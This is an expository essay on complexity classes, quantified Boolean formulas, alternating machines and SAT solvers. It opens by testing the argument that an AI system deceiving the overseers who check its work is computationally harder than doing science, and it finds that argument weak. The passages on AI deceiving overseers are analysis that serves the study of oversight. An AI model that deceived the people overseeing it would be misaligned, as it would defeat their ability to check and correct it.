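# The computational complexity of games against an opponent and of single-agent search

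## The complexity classes behind the comparison

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its main classes can be roughly ordered by difficulty. Many one-player puzzles, including Sudoku, are in the class NP, while many two-player games are in the higher classes PSPACE and EXPTIME. At first glance, this suggests that outwitting an opponent is a harder kind of task than solving a fixed problem.

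The suggestion has some bearing on artificial intelligence (AI), since people hope that advanced AI systems will do science and fear that the same systems will deceive the humans who check their work. The inference runs like this:

1. An overseer (a person or group that checks an AI system's work with limited time, memory and information) reacts to what the system does. Nature does not.
2. Deciding who wins against a reacting opponent is, for many games, among the hardest problems in PSPACE or EXPTIME. Many puzzles are only among the hardest in NP.
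3. So deceiving an overseer should be harder than scientific discovery.

If that were right, an AI system would be able to do frontier science well before it could reliably fool the people watching it, which would be very good news. Anyone who knows the textbook facts might naturally draw this inference. The online essay *Paranoia* makes a claim close to its first premise, without mentioning complexity classes. It considers a world of competent adversaries who predict whatever method a person uses to make sense of things and then feed that person information to exploit it, and it finds no clear way for the person to cope. But in the essay, the person being deceived has the difficulty, and that person is in the overseer's position, whereas the inference puts the difficulty on the deceiver.

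Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, contrasted nature with an opponent in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He pictured the scientist as playing a game against disorganization and asked, in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes, "Is this devil Manichaean or Augustinian?" In theology, the Manichaeans saw evil as an active power at war with good, while Augustine saw it as only the absence of good. Wiener's Manichaean devil wants to win and will bluff like a poker player. The Augustinian devil's method may be very hard to discover, but the devil does not change it afterwards to confuse whoever discovered it. Nature is the Augustinian kind, a fixed environment that may be random or partly hidden but does not choose its behaviour to defeat anyone.

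Wiener's contrast supports the first premise but doesn't establish how much harder the Manichaean devil is to beat, which the complexity classes are supposed to show.

### Problems, sizes and growth

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs. An example is "Does this road map have a route of at most this length between the two marked towns?", where each input is a map, two marked towns and a length limit. The size of an input, n, is roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down. Worst-case complexity is the time or memory an algorithm needs on the hardest input of size n, as n grows.

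Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds it. In exponential growth, n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware does little to make exponential-time algorithms practical on longer inputs. In the same running time, a computer a thousand times faster lets an n³ algorithm handle inputs ten times as long, but a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle inputs only about ten symbols longer.

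The theoretical distinction between polynomial and exponential growth can mislead in practice, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. The distinction also describes only how the work grows with the size of the input. Ordinary chess has one board size, so to assign games like it to a complexity class, theorists study generalized versions played on boards of any size.

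### Four classes

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every input. The road-map question is in P, which is why a navigation app can answer it for a whole continent.

NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku as an everyday example because filling in the grid can be painstaking, while checking a full one takes seconds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding a "clique" of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list is easy to check, since 300 people make only 44,850 pairs. Finding one is hard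 because no known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and even a network of a thousand people contains more than 10²⁶³ such groups.

Basu and Sabin compare the search for new drugs, materials and proofs to solving a Sudoku, where the answer is hard to find and easy to check. The comparison fits mathematics best. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The comparison fits drugs less well, because checking a drug takes a clinical trial.

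PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, regardless of running time. One example comes from a word game in which players take turns naming places, each beginning with the last letter of the previous one, with no repeats. The problem is to decide, given a list of allowed names and a starting name, whether the first player can force a win. A program can do this by following one line of play to its end, then backing up a move and trying the next option. There may be an enormous number of lines, but none is longer than the list of names, and the program only has to store the current one.

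EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size. One example is deciding whether a computer program will stop within a given number of steps, where the limit is written in ordinary digits. The obvious method is to run the program and count its steps. A limit of a trillion takes thirteen digits to write but may require a trillion steps to check this way, and each further digit multiplies the maximum running time by ten.

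### Reductions and completeness

Theorists compare problems by translating one into another. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that rewrites every input of A as an input of B with the same answer. For example, finding 300 people in a network of whom no two are friends reduces to finding a clique of 300. The reduction swaps friends and strangers, so groups of mutual strangers in the original network become cliques in the new one. A fast algorithm for finding cliques can therefore also find groups of mutual strangers quickly.

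A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The general clique problem, in which the size of the group is part of the input, is NP-complete. So are colouring a map with three colours and tens of thousands of other problems. *Computational Complexity* explains that either all of these problems have fast algorithms or none has. The car-journey game, with alphabets and lists of any length, is PSPACE-complete. The step-limit problem is EXPTIME-complete, and so are suitably generalized chess, checkers and Go under Japanese rules.

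Completeness describes how hard a problem is on its hardest inputs. A complete problem can also have many easy inputs, and the inputs that arise in practice may or may not be among them.

### Which classes differ

Each of the four classes contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME

P lies inside NP because a checker that can solve a problem outright does not need the certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a program with m bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states and would loop forever if it repeated one, so a program that stops must do so within exponential time.

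One class can contain another and still be equal to it, so the inference holds only if the classes differ. Theorists have proved only that the two ends of this chain, P and EXPTIME, differ. Suppose a program D reads the text of another program M, of length n, runs M on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite of M's answer. D takes exponential time. Now suppose that some polynomial-time program M always gives the same answers as D. Adding blank lines to M's text increases n without changing what M computes, and with enough of them 2ⁿ exceeds M's running time on that text. D then runs M to completion and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. The problem that D solves is therefore in EXPTIME but not in P.

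It follows that no EXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, because the reductions would let such an algorithm solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time. This result applies to generalized chess and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

The theorem shows that chess is outside P, but it does not show that games are harder than puzzles. Since P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the three inclusions in the chain P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME must be strict, though nobody knows which. NP might equal PSPACE. It might even equal EXPTIME, in which case the hardest puzzles would be as hard as the hardest chess positions. Most theorists would be astonished if either equality held, but the claim that PSPACE games are harder than NP puzzles is still a conjecture.

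The argument with D does not work for smaller classes such as P and NP. D runs M and reverses its answer without using any information about how M works, so the argument would still hold if every program could consult the same oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ, so an argument that holds for every oracle cannot settle whether P equals NP. The same obstacle applies to NP and PSPACE. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists it as one of three proven barriers, each of which rules out a family of proof techniques.

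### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open, although AI systems have recently solved many problems that once seemed comparable. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems, and judges that none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that release, groups the results in theoretical computer science into forty families, and none of the titles among them refers to a separation between any of P, NP and PSPACE.

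Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n), a little more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains why this has little effect on NP as a whole. The travelling salesman problem reduces to 3-SAT, for example, but the reduction adds so many variables that the speedup is lost. Reductions preserve the difference between polynomial and non-polynomial time, but not always finer differences.

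On 23 November, Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI published proofs that VP differs from VNP, both with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1970s. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On an n×n grid, both are sums of the same n! products, each with one entry from every row and column, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in about n³ steps, whereas Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

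An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP consists of the families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and circuit size all grow at most polynomially. VNP consists of the families formed by taking such polynomials and summing over all 0-or-1 settings of some of their variables, which can mean exponentially many terms. The permanent is complete for VNP, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so the two classes are equal only if the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.

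Anthropic's proof shows that the circuits need more than polynomial size, at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound as the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power nᵏ, which equals 2^(k·log n), but they do so slowly. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound does not reach n³ until n is 2²⁷, about 134 million. The smallest known circuits have size about 2ⁿ.

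This does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits can only add and multiply. An ordinary program can also read the digits of a number, compare two numbers and branch on the result, so it might compute the permanent by a method that no algebraic circuit can use. Fortnow gives an example of the difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Deciding whether a simple two-layer logical circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but a fast randomized test can check whether a VP circuit computes anything other than zero by plugging in random numbers. Limits on algebraic circuits may therefore be easier to prove. The new theorem also does not imply the direct Boolean translation of VP ≠ VNP, and even that would only be the claim that small, shallow circuits cannot *count* solutions, which is weaker than the claim that NP problems have no small circuits.

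Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof must rule out every efficient algorithm, including neural networks, and no good approach exists. A reader commented on his post that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres was eventually proved even though it also required ruling out endless possibilities. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. The next day, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt a proof "is not far". He was reacting to OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication needs about n^2.25 operations, a kind of lower bound that he had never expected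 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The techniques used so far seem to favor Fortnow's caution, while the results of the past two months, which cautious forecasters did not expect, seem to favor Aaronson's excitement.

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that NP-complete puzzles have no polynomial-time algorithm. PSPACE-complete games would have none either, because every problem in NP reduces to them. But it would still be a conjecture that the games are harder than the puzzles, because NP could equal PSPACE.

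## Satisfiability with one player and with two

The difference between NP and PSPACE is easiest to see in satisfiability, which has a one-player and a two-player version. Both use the same logical formulas and differ only in who sets the variables.

### One player

A Boolean formula joins variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". The lecture notes *PSPACE-Complete Problems* use this small example:

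(x or y) and (not x or not y)

The first bracket is false only when x and y are both false, and the second only when both are true. The formula is therefore true exactly when x and y differ.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a given formula true. For the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT y), the answer is "yes", and "x true, y false" is a certificate. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings, so finding one that works may take a long search, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every formula. But a certificate is only a list of n values, and one pass through the formula checks it, so SAT is in NP.

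SAT is also NP-complete. Stephen Cook published the proof in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently proved similar results that few people outside Russia knew about for years (Fortnow 2005, *Beyond NP*). The proof describes a whole computation in one formula. For any problem in NP, the run of the program that checks its certificates can be written as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. On the simple machines that theorists use, the content of a cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells in the row above, so a short formula can state that the cell is correct. The full formula joins these short formulas with "and", adds the conditions that the first row contains the input and the last row contains the answer "yes", and leaves the cells that hold the certificate free. Some setting of the variables satisfies the full formula exactly when some certificate makes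 the program answer "yes". The program runs in polynomial time, so the grid and the formula have polynomial size.

### Two players

In SAT, one person chooses every variable. A quantified Boolean formula puts a quantifier in front of each variable, either "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), and the order of the quantifiers matters. The example formula gives three different statements:

| Statement | Quantifiers | Value | Reason |
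|---|---|---|---|
| There are x and y that make the formula true | ∃x ∃y | True | x true and y false will do |
| For every x there is a y that makes it true | ∀x ∃y | True | y can be the opposite of x |
| There is a y that makes it true for every x | ∃y ∀x | False | Whatever y is, x might equal it |

These statements describe a game between two players. Tara wants the formula to be true and sets the "there is" variables. Fred wants it to be false and sets the "for every" variables. They set the variables from left to right, and each sees all the earlier choices. The quantified formula is true exactly when Tara has a winning strategy, a rule for her moves that wins whatever Fred does.

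In the second statement, Fred sets x first, and Tara wins by setting y to the opposite value. In the third, Tara has to set y first, and Fred wins by copying her. The players have the same aims and options in both games, so only the order of moves decides who wins.

A switch between the two quantifiers is an alternation. The quantifier depth of a statement is its number of blocks, where each run of the same quantifier counts as one block. The first statement has depth 1 and the other two have depth 2. In a game, the depth is the number of turns, and a player may set many variables in one turn.

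"For every" covers all of Fred's possible moves, so a winning strategy for Tara has to beat a perfect opponent. The problem changes if Fred chooses his moves in some other way. He might toss coins, or he might follow a fast procedure that Tara knows. In the second case, she can work out his replies in advance, so deciding whether she can win is again in NP.

### Certificates and strategies

TQBF, short for "true quantified Boolean formulas", is the problem of deciding whether a quantified formula is true. Suppose Fred and Tara each set n variables in turn, with Fred going first. Tara's first move depends on one choice of Fred's, her second on two, and so on. A table of her strategy needs an entry for each sequence of moves Fred could have made before each of her turns, which gives 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries. With 50 moves each, the table has about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ entries, whereas a certificate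 for a SAT formula with 50 variables has 50.

Some strategies have a much shorter description. Take n copies of the example formula, each with its own x and y, and let Fred and Tara play them one after another. The rule "Always choose the opposite of Fred's last move" beats all 2ⁿ sequences of moves by Fred, which is easy to verify because each copy can be checked separately. But nobody knows whether such a short rule exists for every game that Tara can win, or how to find one whenever it does. Even when Tara has a short rule, no known method can quickly confirm in general that it beats every sequence.

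The problem with certificates arises even without an exchange of moves. A claim that a formula has *no* satisfying setting is a claim about every setting, so it has one "for every" block and no reply. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for all such claims. A person working alone to show that a puzzle has no solution faces the same problem.

If NP equalled PSPACE, every true quantified formula would have short evidence that is easy to check. According to *PSPACE-Complete Problems*, the apparent lack of such evidence is part of the reason people conjecture that the two classes differ. This is a reasonable but weak ground for the conjecture, since the evidence would not have to be a strategy. The statement that a number is prime also looks like a claim about every possible divisor, but in 1975 Vaughan Pratt found short certificates of primality that don't list divisors to rule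 out.

### Evaluating the game with little memory

A simple recursive program can decide any quantified formula. It tries both values of the first variable and applies the same procedure to the rest of the formula each time. For the formula to be true, at least one result must be true if the quantifier is "there is", and both must be true if it is "for every". Once every variable has a value, the program evaluates the plain formula.

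For "there is a y for every x", the program looks for a value of y that makes the formula true for both values of x. It first sets y to false, and the formula is false when x is false. It then sets y to true, and the formula is true when x is false but false when x is true. Neither value of y works, so the answer is "false".

With n variables, the program may have to evaluate the plain formula 2ⁿ times. But like the program for the place-naming game, it only has to store the current line of play. Its memory use therefore grows in proportion to the length of the formula, which puts TQBF in PSPACE.

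### Why the game is PSPACE-complete

Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that every problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF. Cook's grid does not work here unchanged, because a program with m bits of memory can run for about 2ᵐ steps, and a grid with that many rows is far too large to write out.

The proof treats each complete snapshot of the program's memory as a point, with an arrow to the snapshot that follows it. Rao (2012), in *Lecture 6 PSPACE*, describes the task as encoding connectivity in this exponentially large graph: the formula has to state that a path leads from the starting snapshot A to an accepting snapshot B. A path of at most 2ᵐ steps has a middle, so the claim amounts to this:

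There is a snapshot M such that A leads to M in at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps, and M leads to B in at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps.

Each half can be split again in the same way. But this statement contains two shorter claims, each of those would contain two more, and after m rounds the formula would be as long as the grid. Stockmeyer and Meyer avoided this with a "for every" quantifier, using a technique from Walter Savitch's work on memory:

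There is a snapshot M such that, for every pair (C, D) that is either (A, M) or (M, B), C leads to D in at most 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps.

The statement now contains only one shorter claim, which covers both halves. Each round adds three snapshots of m bits. After m rounds, the claim is about a single step, which an ordinary formula can describe. For a program with 100 bits of memory, the grid might have 10³⁰ rows, while the quantified formula needs about 100 × 300 = 30,000 variables, plus a few more for the last step. Fortnow notes that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when the part after the quantifiers is a list of three-part conditions, as in 3-SAT.

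The same construction can be read as an argument between Tara and Fred. Tara claims that the program ends with "yes" and names the snapshot halfway through the run. Fred picks the half he doubts, and Tara names the snapshot in the middle of that half. After m rounds they disagree about one step, which anyone can check. If Tara's original claim is true, she can defend it by always naming the real snapshot. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever snapshot she names, and Fred can keep choosing a false half until a single false step remains.

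The program in this argument had no opponent. It ran in limited memory, and Fred came in only when the proof compressed its long run into a short formula. PSPACE-hardness is therefore not specific to conflict, because predicting a long solitary computation can be as hard as winning a game. This weakens the argument that deception is in a harder class than science because it has an opponent, since a fixed environment can also carry out long computations.

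### The polynomial hierarchy

A hierarchy of classes for games with a fixed number of turns lies between NP and PSPACE. Meyer and Stockmeyer introduced it in 1972 after trying to classify the problem of whether a formula is the shortest one with its meaning. To show that a formula is *not* the shortest, one must find a shorter formula that agrees with it on every setting of the variables. This claim has a "there is" followed by a "for every", and the problem of deciding it does not seem to be in NP.

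The polynomial hierarchy extends this pattern. A problem is in Σₖ, level k of the hierarchy, if its "yes" inputs x are exactly those for which

∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ … R(x, y₁, …, yₖ)

is true. The statement has k alternating blocks, each y is a string of polynomial length, and R is a test that runs in polynomial time. The classes Πₖ have the same form but start with "for every", and they contain the problems of Σₖ with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

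| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R(x) | Does this setting make the formula true? |
| 1 | ∃y₁ | Does any setting make the formula true? |
| 2 | ∃y₁ ∀y₂ | Is there a formula of at most s symbols that agrees with this one on every setting? |
| 3 | ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ | Are there d points such that, for every way of choosing some of them, a set in this collection contains exactly the chosen ones? |

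Level 0 is P and level 1 is NP. The level 3 question concerns the VC dimension, a measure from learning theory of how flexible a collection of sets is. Fortnow reports that this question is complete for level 3 when a circuit describes the sets, and that Christopher Umans proved a version of the level 2 example complete for level 2.

Meyer and Stockmeyer also gave a complete problem for each level. For level k, the problem is deciding whether quantified formulas that start with "there is" and have k blocks of quantifiers are true. This is SAT when k = 1, and TQBF when the number of blocks is unlimited.

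A fixed number of alternations keeps a problem at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, however large the input. "There are 500 values such that for every choice of 500 others" has a thousand variables but only two blocks of quantifiers. As far as anyone knows, TQBF is PSPACE-complete only if the number of blocks can grow with the input. A game with a fixed number of turns is easier still if each turn offers only polynomially many moves. On an n × n chessboard a player has at most about n⁴ possible moves, so a forced mate in three, with five moves between the two players, involves at most about n²⁰ lines of play. That is too many to search on a large board, but it is polynomial in n, so the problem is in P.

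### What P = NP would do to the hierarchy

If P equalled NP, every fixed level would collapse to P. A level 2 problem has the form "there is a y₁ such that the test R succeeds for every y₂". For a given y₁, the question "is there a y₂ that makes R fail?" is in NP, so a fast algorithm would answer it, and reversing the answer would show whether R succeeds for every y₂. Replacing the inner block with this algorithm leaves "there is a y₁ that passes a fast test", which is again in NP and therefore in P. A level k problem needs k such replacements.

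This argument does not extend to PSPACE. Each replacement applies the fast algorithm to the result of the previous one, so the running times compound. Suppose each replacement squares the running time, starting from n. Three replacements give n⁸ and ten give n¹⁰²⁴, which are both polynomials. With n replacements the exponent is 2ⁿ, and the running time is no longer polynomial. Computational Complexity points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use. Even a quite fast algorithm for SAT can give one that slow for ten turns.

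P could therefore equal NP while PSPACE remained larger than both. Puzzles with short certificates and every game with a fixed number of turns would then be easy, but longer games could still be hard. The difference between games and puzzles that the original inference relies on could therefore remain even if P = NP.

PSPACE might also equal the whole polynomial hierarchy, but then the hierarchy would have only finitely many distinct levels. TQBF would be in some level k, and because everything in PSPACE reduces to TQBF, all higher levels would equal level k. A game with a million turns would then translate into a game with k turns. Most theorists doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out.

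If every game Tara can win had a winning strategy that a polynomial-size circuit could compute, then "Tara can win" would mean "there is a circuit that wins against every sequence of moves by Fred". That is a level 2 statement, so PSPACE would collapse to level 2. Therefore, if the hierarchy does not collapse, some formula games that Tara can win have no compact winning strategy, even in the form of a large neural network. This applies only to perfect play on the hardest formulas, and a compact strategy may still win most games or beat most opponents.

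Counting the solutions of NP problems is at least as hard as deciding who wins a game with a fixed number of turns. Seinosuke Toda proved that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to this kind of counting and so, as Computational Complexity explains, to computing the permanent.

### Alternating machines

The relation between games and memory holds for much more than formulas. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defined a theoretical machine that can branch in two ways. In an existential state, the machine accepts if at least one of its possible next steps leads to acceptance. In a universal state, it accepts only if all of them do. The machine can be pictured as a process that starts a copy of itself for each option and waits for the results. Nobody expects to build one, since the number of copies can double at every step. It is useful for classifying problems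 because its existential states correspond to Tara's moves and its universal states to Fred's. A machine with only existential states solves exactly the NP problems in polynomial time.

The main theorem has two parts that matter for games:

- Alternating polynomial time = PSPACE
- Alternating polynomial space = EXPTIME

Alternation moves each class up one place, so a limit on time becomes a limit on memory (usually called "space"), and a limit on memory becomes an exponentially larger limit on time.

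The first equality generalizes the two arguments about TQBF. An ordinary machine can simulate an alternating machine that runs for T steps by searching the tree of its possible runs and storing only the current branch, which takes memory proportional to T. Conversely, an alternating machine can simulate a program with S bits of memory by guessing the middle snapshot in an existential state and checking both halves in a universal state. It does this about S times, and writing down each snapshot takes about S steps, so the total is about S² steps. The time an alternating machine needs and the memory an ordinary machine needs therefore differ by at most a squaring.

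In the second equality, the machine has limited memory but may run for exponentially many steps, like a long game on a board of moderate size. Storing the current branch would now take exponential memory, so an ordinary machine needs another method. With S bits of memory, the alternating machine has at most exponentially many positions, each a snapshot of the machine. The ordinary machine lists them all, labels the finished ones as won or lost for Tara, and labels the rest "unknown". It then goes through the list repeatedly, updating the labels, until a pass changes nothing. A position where Tara moves is won if at least one next position is won, and a position where Fred moves is won if all the next positions are. The rules for lost positions are the same with the players swapped. Each pass except the last settles at least one more position, so the number of passes is at most the number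 of positions, and the total time is exponential in S. Tara cannot force a win from any position still unknown at the end.

For the converse, an alternating machine with polynomial memory has to simulate a computation that runs for exponential time. The grid of such a computation has exponentially many rows and possibly exponentially many columns, and even a single row may be too long to store. Chandra and colleagues solved this by having the machine check one cell at a time:

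1. Tara claims that a certain cell in a certain row shows the program accepting.
2. She names four neighbouring symbols in the row above. They have to produce the claimed symbol under the program's rules, or she loses.
3. Fred picks one of the four, and Tara has to defend it in the same way, one row further up.
4. When they reach the first row, they compare the symbol with the input.

If Tara's claim is true, she can name the real symbols on every turn. If it is false, at least one of her four symbols must be false, because the four real ones would have produced the real symbol below. Fred picks a false one each time until they reach the first row, where the error is plain to see. The game may last exponentially many turns, but the machine only has to store the current symbols and the row and column numbers, and even a row number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

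The two kinds of game therefore differ in their number of turns. In the general form of the shorter kind, as Fortnow describes it, two players take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of steps, and then a polynomial-time judge reads the bits and determines the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. If play can continue for exponentially many turns, as long as each position fits in polynomial memory, the problem can be EXPTIME-complete. Stockmeyer and Chandra used the second equality to describe such a game, and since P and EXPTIME differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell who wins it. Nobody has proved the same for games with only polynomially many turns, which would include any conversation between an AI system and its overseer.

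## Satisfiability solvers and the gap between worst cases and typical cases

All the hardness results so far concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for SAT fails on infinitely many formulas, since a lookup table could repair a finite number of failures. The failures could still be extremely rare. Any NP-complete problem can be modified so that the answer is "no" unless the first half of the input is all zeros, in which case the answer is the original problem's answer for the second half. The modified problem is still NP-complete, because adding an equal number of zeros in front of an input to the original problem gives an input to the modified one with the same answer. Yet a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one in 2^(n/2) inputs of n bits. The same construction works for PSPACE-complete games.

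### Easy on average, hard on purpose

Average-case complexity measures difficulty over inputs drawn at random from some distribution. Leonid Levin founded the theory in the 1980s. He did not define a fast program by its average running time, because the same program could then count as fast on one machine and slow on another. For example, a program that takes n steps on every input except one in 2ⁿ, where it takes 2ⁿ steps, has an average time of about n + 1. On a slower machine that squares every running time, the rare input takes 4ⁿ steps and the average rises above 2ⁿ. Levin averaged a small power of the running time instead. Equivalently, a program is fast on average if the fraction of inputs of size n that take more than t steps is at most nᶜ/t^ε, for some constants c and ε above zero. Cutting the unsolved fraction to a tenth then takes only a constant factor more time.

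In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with the theorems known at the time. He presented them through a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and a teacher who wants to embarrass him with problems whose answers the class can check. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, exist in two of the worlds.

| World | What is true there | Can the teacher defeat Gauss? |
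|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful | No |
| Heuristica | NP has hard inputs but is easy on average | Only by spending about as long finding a problem as Gauss spends solving it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but the teacher cannot solve the problem either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes, and the teacher knows the answer |
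| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes, and the teacher can share the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Nobody has proved which world is ours, though anyone who relies on public-key encryption is assuming that it is Cryptomania. The contest shows a second difference between an opponent and a fixed environment. The teacher moves only once, so there is almost no alternation, but he can search for hard inputs, which a fixed environment may produce only without searching. In Heuristica even a hostile teacher would gain little, because hard inputs would exist but take a lot of computation to find.

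### Random 3-SAT

The best-studied random inputs are 3-SAT formulas. Each clause (a three-part condition) contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. The number of clauses per variable matters most. When it is low, nearly every formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. Nearly every formula with a high ratio has no solution, and contradictions appear early in the search. The change is abrupt and comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable for large formulas. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that a standard search program took longest close to this ratio, where about half of the formulas have solutions.

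A simple calculation overestimates the number of clauses per variable at which most random formulas stop having solutions. Each clause rules out one in eight settings of the variables, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls to 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. At 4.27 clauses per variable, half of the formulas with 200 variables have no solution, but the average is still about 48 billion because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

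Random formulas well above the threshold are easier only in comparison with those near it. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that they almost always need exponentially long refutations in resolution, the system of reasoning that most solvers use. The exponent shrinks as the number of clauses grows, but it remains proportional to n.

Small formulas aren't necessarily easy either. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026), which describes an automatic search for difficult formulas, compares five solvers on several small ones. All five solved a formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses (4.27 per variable) in under seven seconds, but none finished one with 160 variables and 7,308 clauses within a minute.

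### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The method sets variables one at a time, follows the consequences, and turns each dead end into a new clause that prevents similar dead ends. Take this formula with five variables:

1. (not a or not c or d)
2. (not d or e)
3. (not a or not d or not e)
4. (c or e)
5. (not b or d or not e)

The solver begins by guessing that a is true and then that b is true. Neither guess forces anything. It then guesses that c is true, and the consequences follow quickly:

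- Clause 1 now requires d to be true, since its other two parts are false.
- Clause 2 then requires e to be true.
- Clause 3 is now false, because a, d and e are all true.

The solver traces this conflict backwards. Clause 3 failed because of a, d and e, but d alone forced e, through clause 2. So a and d can never both be true, and the solver adds the clause (not a or not d). This step, called resolution, combines two clauses and cancels a variable that is negated in one but not the other. The new clause rules out a quarter of the 32 settings, most of which the solver has never tried.

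The solver then cancels its guesses about c and b and keeps only a, because the guess about b played no part in the conflict. The new clause makes d false, clause 1 makes c false, clause 4 makes e true and clause 5 makes b false. All five clauses now hold. A simple backtracking program would have kept b true, tried c as false, and run into a second conflict before it returned to b.

If a conflict arises when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution. The learned clauses then form a proof that a separate program can check. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) lists the refinements that make the method fast, including rules for choosing the next variable, discarding learned clauses and restarting the search.

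Because the method relies on resolution, it has the same weaknesses. For example, a formula stating that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with one pigeon per hole is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of resolution refutations of such formulas grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver can avoid this growth by first detecting that the pigeons are interchangeable and adding clauses that fix their order.

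### What SAT solvers manage

The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on formulas that researchers and companies submit, many of them from checking hardware and software. Some have more than a million variables. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning single-processor solver solved 327 of 400 formulas, or 82%, within 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each.

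Unsatisfiable formulas have no known short certificate, but solvers did nearly as well on them as on satisfiable ones. The leading solver in the satisfiable category solved 173 formulas, and the leading solver in the unsatisfiable category solved 161. Without a short certificate, proofs of unsatisfiability can be long, and the organizers allowed 45,000 seconds to check one, nine times the limit for finding it. Codel and colleagues report, however, that checking usually takes about as long as solving.

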